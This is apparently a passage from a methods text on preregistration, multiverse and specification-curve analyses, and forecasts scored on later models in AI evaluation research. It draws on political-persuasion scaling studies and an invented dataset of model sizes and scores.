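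Deviations from preregistered plans are common because researchers discover things they could not have planned for. The usual view is that a deviation does little harm if the paper reports the planned result beside the new one. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) is a recent example from AI evaluation, with studies that an AI agent, Claude, designed and ran under a human author's direction. Before each study's first model call, the plan fixed the hypotheses, the budget, a stopping rule and "kill conditions". One re-grading of old results was never registered, and the paper labels every figure from it exploratory. The paper also notes that no human rated anything in the studies, so errors that look right to a language model could remain despite registration.

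Exploratory work needs freedom, and researchers have found many surprising model behaviours when they weren't testing a hypothesis. Vaccaro replies that preregistration restricts only what researchers may call a planned test. They can still explore freely, label the results as exploratory, and register a new study to confirm them.

Vaccaro also argues that preregistration is useful for cheap AI experiments, because they make it easy to try many prompts and models and report only the ones that worked. Horton and colleagues had argued in 2023 that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, since anyone can rerun it. But rerunning the published version would reproduce the result without revealing the earlier attempts. Vaccaro's template therefore has a question about how many prompts and models the researcher tried before registering. A dishonest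 researcher can lie about this, and with public models nobody can check whether she ran the whole study first.

### Running every reasonable analysis

A researcher who can't justify one choice over another can report the results of both. Steegen et al. (2016) called the full version of this a multiverse analysis. The researcher lists every decision in preparing the data and the reasonable options for each, removes combinations whose options contradict each other, and runs the same test on the data set produced by each remaining combination.

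Steegen et al. reanalyzed a published claim that fertility affects how religious women are, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. The original analysis of 275 women gave p = 0.012. Steegen et al. identified five decisions in the analysis, such as which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile and whether to exclude women with irregular cycles. Most of the options they considered for these decisions came from the original researchers' own papers. The options gave 180 combinations, of which 120 were consistent. Only seven of those 120 produced a significant result, or about 6%, which is close to the 5% one would expect on average if there were no effect.

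Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, proposed a similar method with three steps:

1. Define the set of reasonable specifications, meaning those that fit the theory, are statistically valid and don't duplicate one another.
2. Estimate them all and plot the results from lowest to highest. Below each estimate, mark the choices that produced it, so that readers can see which ones matter.
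3. Test whether the results as a whole are more extreme than they would be if there were no effect.

Simonsohn and colleagues' main example is a study which reported that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Critics had published four letters, each arguing for a different analysis. Simonsohn and colleagues found 1,728 reasonable specifications, with estimates ranging from 1 fewer death to 12 more. Most estimates were in the predicted direction, but only 37 of those were statistically significant.

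The Alder and Birch data show how the first two steps work. With the power law fixed, suppose the researcher considers three choices: whether to give each family its own intercept, whether to leave out the 16-billion Alder model, and whether to leave out models below 2 billion parameters. The eight slopes are:

| Fit | All models | Without 16-billion Alder | 2 billion and above | 2 billion and above, without 16-billion Alder |
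|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Intercept for each family | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

All eight slopes are positive, and three, all in the first row, are significant. The suspicious-looking exclusion of the 16-billion model changes the slope by at most 0.04, whereas adding family intercepts cuts it by roughly half or more.

### The joint test

Eight positive slopes out of eight are weaker evidence than they seem, because the analyses share most of their data and so tend to agree even when they are wrong. The third step accounts for this overlap by shuffling. For the hurricanes, Simonsohn and colleagues reassign the names at random, which breaks any link between names and deaths but leaves everything else in the data unchanged. They then rerun all 1,728 specifications on each shuffled data set. The p-value for the whole curve is the share of shuffled data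 sets whose curve is at least as extreme as the real one, judged for example by its median estimate.

In the invented study, the researcher can shuffle the scores among the sizes within each family. Alder's four scores have 24 possible orders and Birch's three have 6, giving 144 combinations. The average of the eight real slopes is 0.23. In 24 of the 144 combinations, including the real one, the average is at least that high, so the joint p-value is 0.17. Together, the eight analyses are weak evidence that size matters.

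Shuffling within families leaves the gap between Alder and Birch in place, so that gap can't count as evidence for an effect of size. The test assumes that, if size had no effect, any order of scores within a family would be equally likely. Hurricane names were nearly random, but nobody assigns model sizes at random, and a family whose small models are distilled would violate the assumption. For data without random assignment, Simonsohn and colleagues recommend bootstrapping, which resamples the data, but seven models are too few for it to work well.

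### Which analyses belong in the set

The share of analyses that support a claim depends on which analyses the researcher includes. Del Giudice and Gangestad objected in 2021 that many multiverse studies mix interchangeable options with options that are worse or that answer a different question. A real effect can then look fragile because most of the analyses were bad. The eight slopes above have this problem because the single line and the family intercepts answer different questions, and the intercepts are better for estimating the effect of size within a family. The researcher should report the two rows separately, because an average of 0.23 describes neither. Adding more versions of the single line would raise the average without adding evidence.

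Simonsohn and colleagues accept that competent researchers will disagree about which analyses are valid. They argue that a specification curve at least shows whether two researchers differ because they accept different analyses or because each picked a few convenient results from the same set of analyses. They also suggest registering the whole set in advance, so that nobody can add or remove analyses to make the results look better. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses to Explore the Impact of Different Data-Processing and Analysis Decisions* (2025) proposes collecting the options from many researchers instead of relying on one team's judgement.

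In a many-analysts study, several teams analyse the same data independently. In a project published in 2018, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same data and asked them whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not. The estimated odds of a red card for darker-skinned players ranged from 0.89 to 2.93 times those for lighter-skinned players. The teams had no obvious reason to favour one answer, so the spread came largely from honest differences in method. A safety organisation could easily run such a study, since it would only need to share a table of model scores that fits on one page.

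Experiments on language models can have very large multiverses of design and analysis choices. Vaccaro tested whether models show anchoring, in which a number mentioned beforehand pulls an estimate towards it. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and outlier rule, the effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher could have picked three models from different developers that all showed human-like anchoring and presented them as a robustness check. METR tested many choices when it reviewed its time horizons, but not every combination.

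Multiverse analyses also can't supply missing data. If every specification uses the same two model families, their agreement reveals nothing about a third.

### What the persuasion studies planned and what they added

Two large studies of political persuasion are among the few safety-relevant scaling studies with preregistered analyses. They also show how much a forecast can depend on choices the preregistration did not specify.

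The first study, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), used 24 language models to write 720 short messages on ten US political issues. The researchers randomly assigned 25,982 Americans to read a message from a model, a message from a person or no message, and then measured their agreement with the position the messages argued for on a 100-point scale. Twenty-two of the models were open models from five families, with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. The researchers gave these 22 the same instruction tuning so that differences in developers' final training would not distort the comparison. The other two were GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, whose sizes are secret, so the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for each.

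The preregistered analysis fitted a straight line to persuasive effect against the natural logarithm of model size. The slope was 1.26 percentage points (95% interval 0.65 to 1.87), or about 2.9 points for each tenfold increase in size. The result held when Hackenburg and colleagues excluded the smallest model, which was something of an outlier, when they included an effect for each model family, and when they used other sizes for the two closed models.

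Their best-known conclusion, that persuasiveness may soon reach an effective ceiling, rests on two analyses that were not preregistered. It doesn't follow from the straight line in log model size, which has no ceiling. Extending that line from 300 billion to 30 trillion parameters would add another 5.8 points.

The first concerns what Hackenburg and colleagues call task completion. Each message got one point for being legible, one for staying on topic and one for arguing for the assigned side. After adjustment for this score, the effect of model size shrank towards zero and was no longer significant. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus already had full marks, so if larger models persuade better only because they complete the task more reliably, making models larger still would add little persuasiveness. Size may still have an effect, since it may help by improving the writing. The adjustment also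 doesn't prove that task completion is the cause, because the scores weren't assigned at random. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may only be correlated with something else that matters.

The second analysis compared the planned line with four other curves. A log-logistic curve, which levels off, had the best AIC, about 9 points better than the line and 3 better than an ordinary logistic curve. When the researchers left out one model at a time, the log-logistic curve's average prediction error was 1.40, compared with 1.47 for the line. This advantage is small, but the choice of curve changes the forecast a lot. At 30 trillion parameters, the log-logistic curve predicts messages only 1.25 points more persuasive than at 300 billion, while a power law predicts a gain of perhaps 5 points, a difference that could matter a great deal in an election.

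The first version of the paper, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models* (2024), used the word "law" in its title and tested only adding quadratic and cubic terms to the line. The journal version dropped the word "law", added the rival curves and labelled its comparison of the curves exploratory.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) preregistered a comparison between a straight line and a flexible curve for the second study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. The study involved 76,977 British adults, most of whom discussed a political issue with a model instead of reading a single message. Across 17 base models, a tenfold increase in training compute raised the persuasive effect by 1.59 points (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). The flexible curve did not predict left-out models significantly better, so they kept the line.

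Again, an analysis outside the plan changes what the result means for forecasting. The slope was 1.83 points among models that the researchers had tuned in the same way, but 0.32 (interval −1.18 to 1.85) among models tuned by their own developers, a group that includes frontier models. The researchers estimated that GPT-4.5 used about 5.5 times as much compute as GPT-4o, so the preregistered slope predicts it would be about 1.2 points more persuasive. Instead, it was 1.25 points less persuasive than the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than an August 2024 version of the same estimated size, a larger difference than the line predicts for a hundredfold increase in compute.

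The preregistered slope is good evidence that larger models persuade better when their final training is the same, but it predicts poorly which new commercial model will persuade best. Models can also be strong persuaders even if size has only a modest effect. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI is now more persuasive than experts in written conversation. The human competitors in that study included four world champion debaters.

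### Forecasts scored on later models

Researchers can run existing models before they register a plan. A prediction test avoids this problem by forecasting the result for a model that doesn't exist yet. The researcher fits a curve to current models and publishes the forecast with an interval. She also specifies in advance which new models will qualify, the exact test and settings, and how she will score the forecast. When the first qualifying model comes out, she runs the test unchanged and publishes the result, even if the forecast was wrong.

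The scoring rule matters because a very wide interval almost never misses. The first forecast for the Alder and Birch data, from 4% to 62% at 1,000 billion parameters, would have been hard to prove wrong. A common rule, the interval score, penalises both width and misses. For an 80% interval it is

score = width + 10 × (distance by which the result misses the interval),

and lower is better. The 10 is 2 divided by 0.2, the chance of a miss that the interval allows.

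Suppose the researcher registers two forecasts for a future 64-billion Alder model. The single line predicts that it will help with 7.3% of harmful requests, with an 80% interval from 4.2% to 12.4%. The fit with family intercepts predicts 3.9%, with an interval from 2.6% to 5.8%. The model then helps with 3.5%. Measured in natural logarithms, the first interval is 1.08 wide and misses by 0.19, for a score of about 3.0. The second is 0.81 wide and contains the result, for a score of 0.8. She now has a reason, from one new model, to prefer family intercepts, and it doesn't depend on any choice she made after seeing the result.

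A forecast for one model is a weak test, because even a sound 80% interval misses one time in five. Ten forecasts for models from different families would be much more informative. If the intervals were sound and the misses independent, five or fewer of the ten intervals would contain the actual result only about 3% of the time.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, tested the same idea on studies that use language models to label data. They chose two tasks in which they knew there was no effect to find. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. In the other, models judged which of two days' food logs had fewer calories. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. When a combination produced a false effect on one model, they checked whether it did so again on the next model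 released. The false effect disappeared in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the food logs.

Most of this check used models that already existed. But Thomas and colleagues also registered their plan on 25 March 2026, six days before the release of Grok 4.20, the first qualifying model. Six of the seven false effects on the previous model disappeared.

The 73% disappearance rate for false effects in the food-log task is close to what random guessing would produce. A result counted as a false effect if at least 53 of 100 answers favoured the second day. Random guessing would reach 53 about 31% of the time, so roughly 69% of such results would disappear on a new run anyway. The protocol does protect against chance findings, which is useful, but this task gives little evidence about whether a deliberately biased prompt would also fail on the next model.

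The wait for a new model is short. For the four developers in the study, it averaged about two weeks from a random day. Researchers studying scaling may have to wait longer because they need a model of a particular size or family. Thomas and colleagues recommend eligibility rules precise enough for an outsider to apply, including how to treat an entirely new family. Without such rules, a researcher could exclude the next Qwen model for the same reasons that Chaudhary and colleagues gave for excluding the last one.

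Prediction tests check a curve only at the sizes new models reach, and rival curves differ most at much larger sizes. The most important forecast for safety is the size or date at which models become dangerous, but by the time it can be scored, it may be too late to act on it. A researcher can preregister forecasts for several intermediate sizes, along with the number of misses that would make her abandon the curve.
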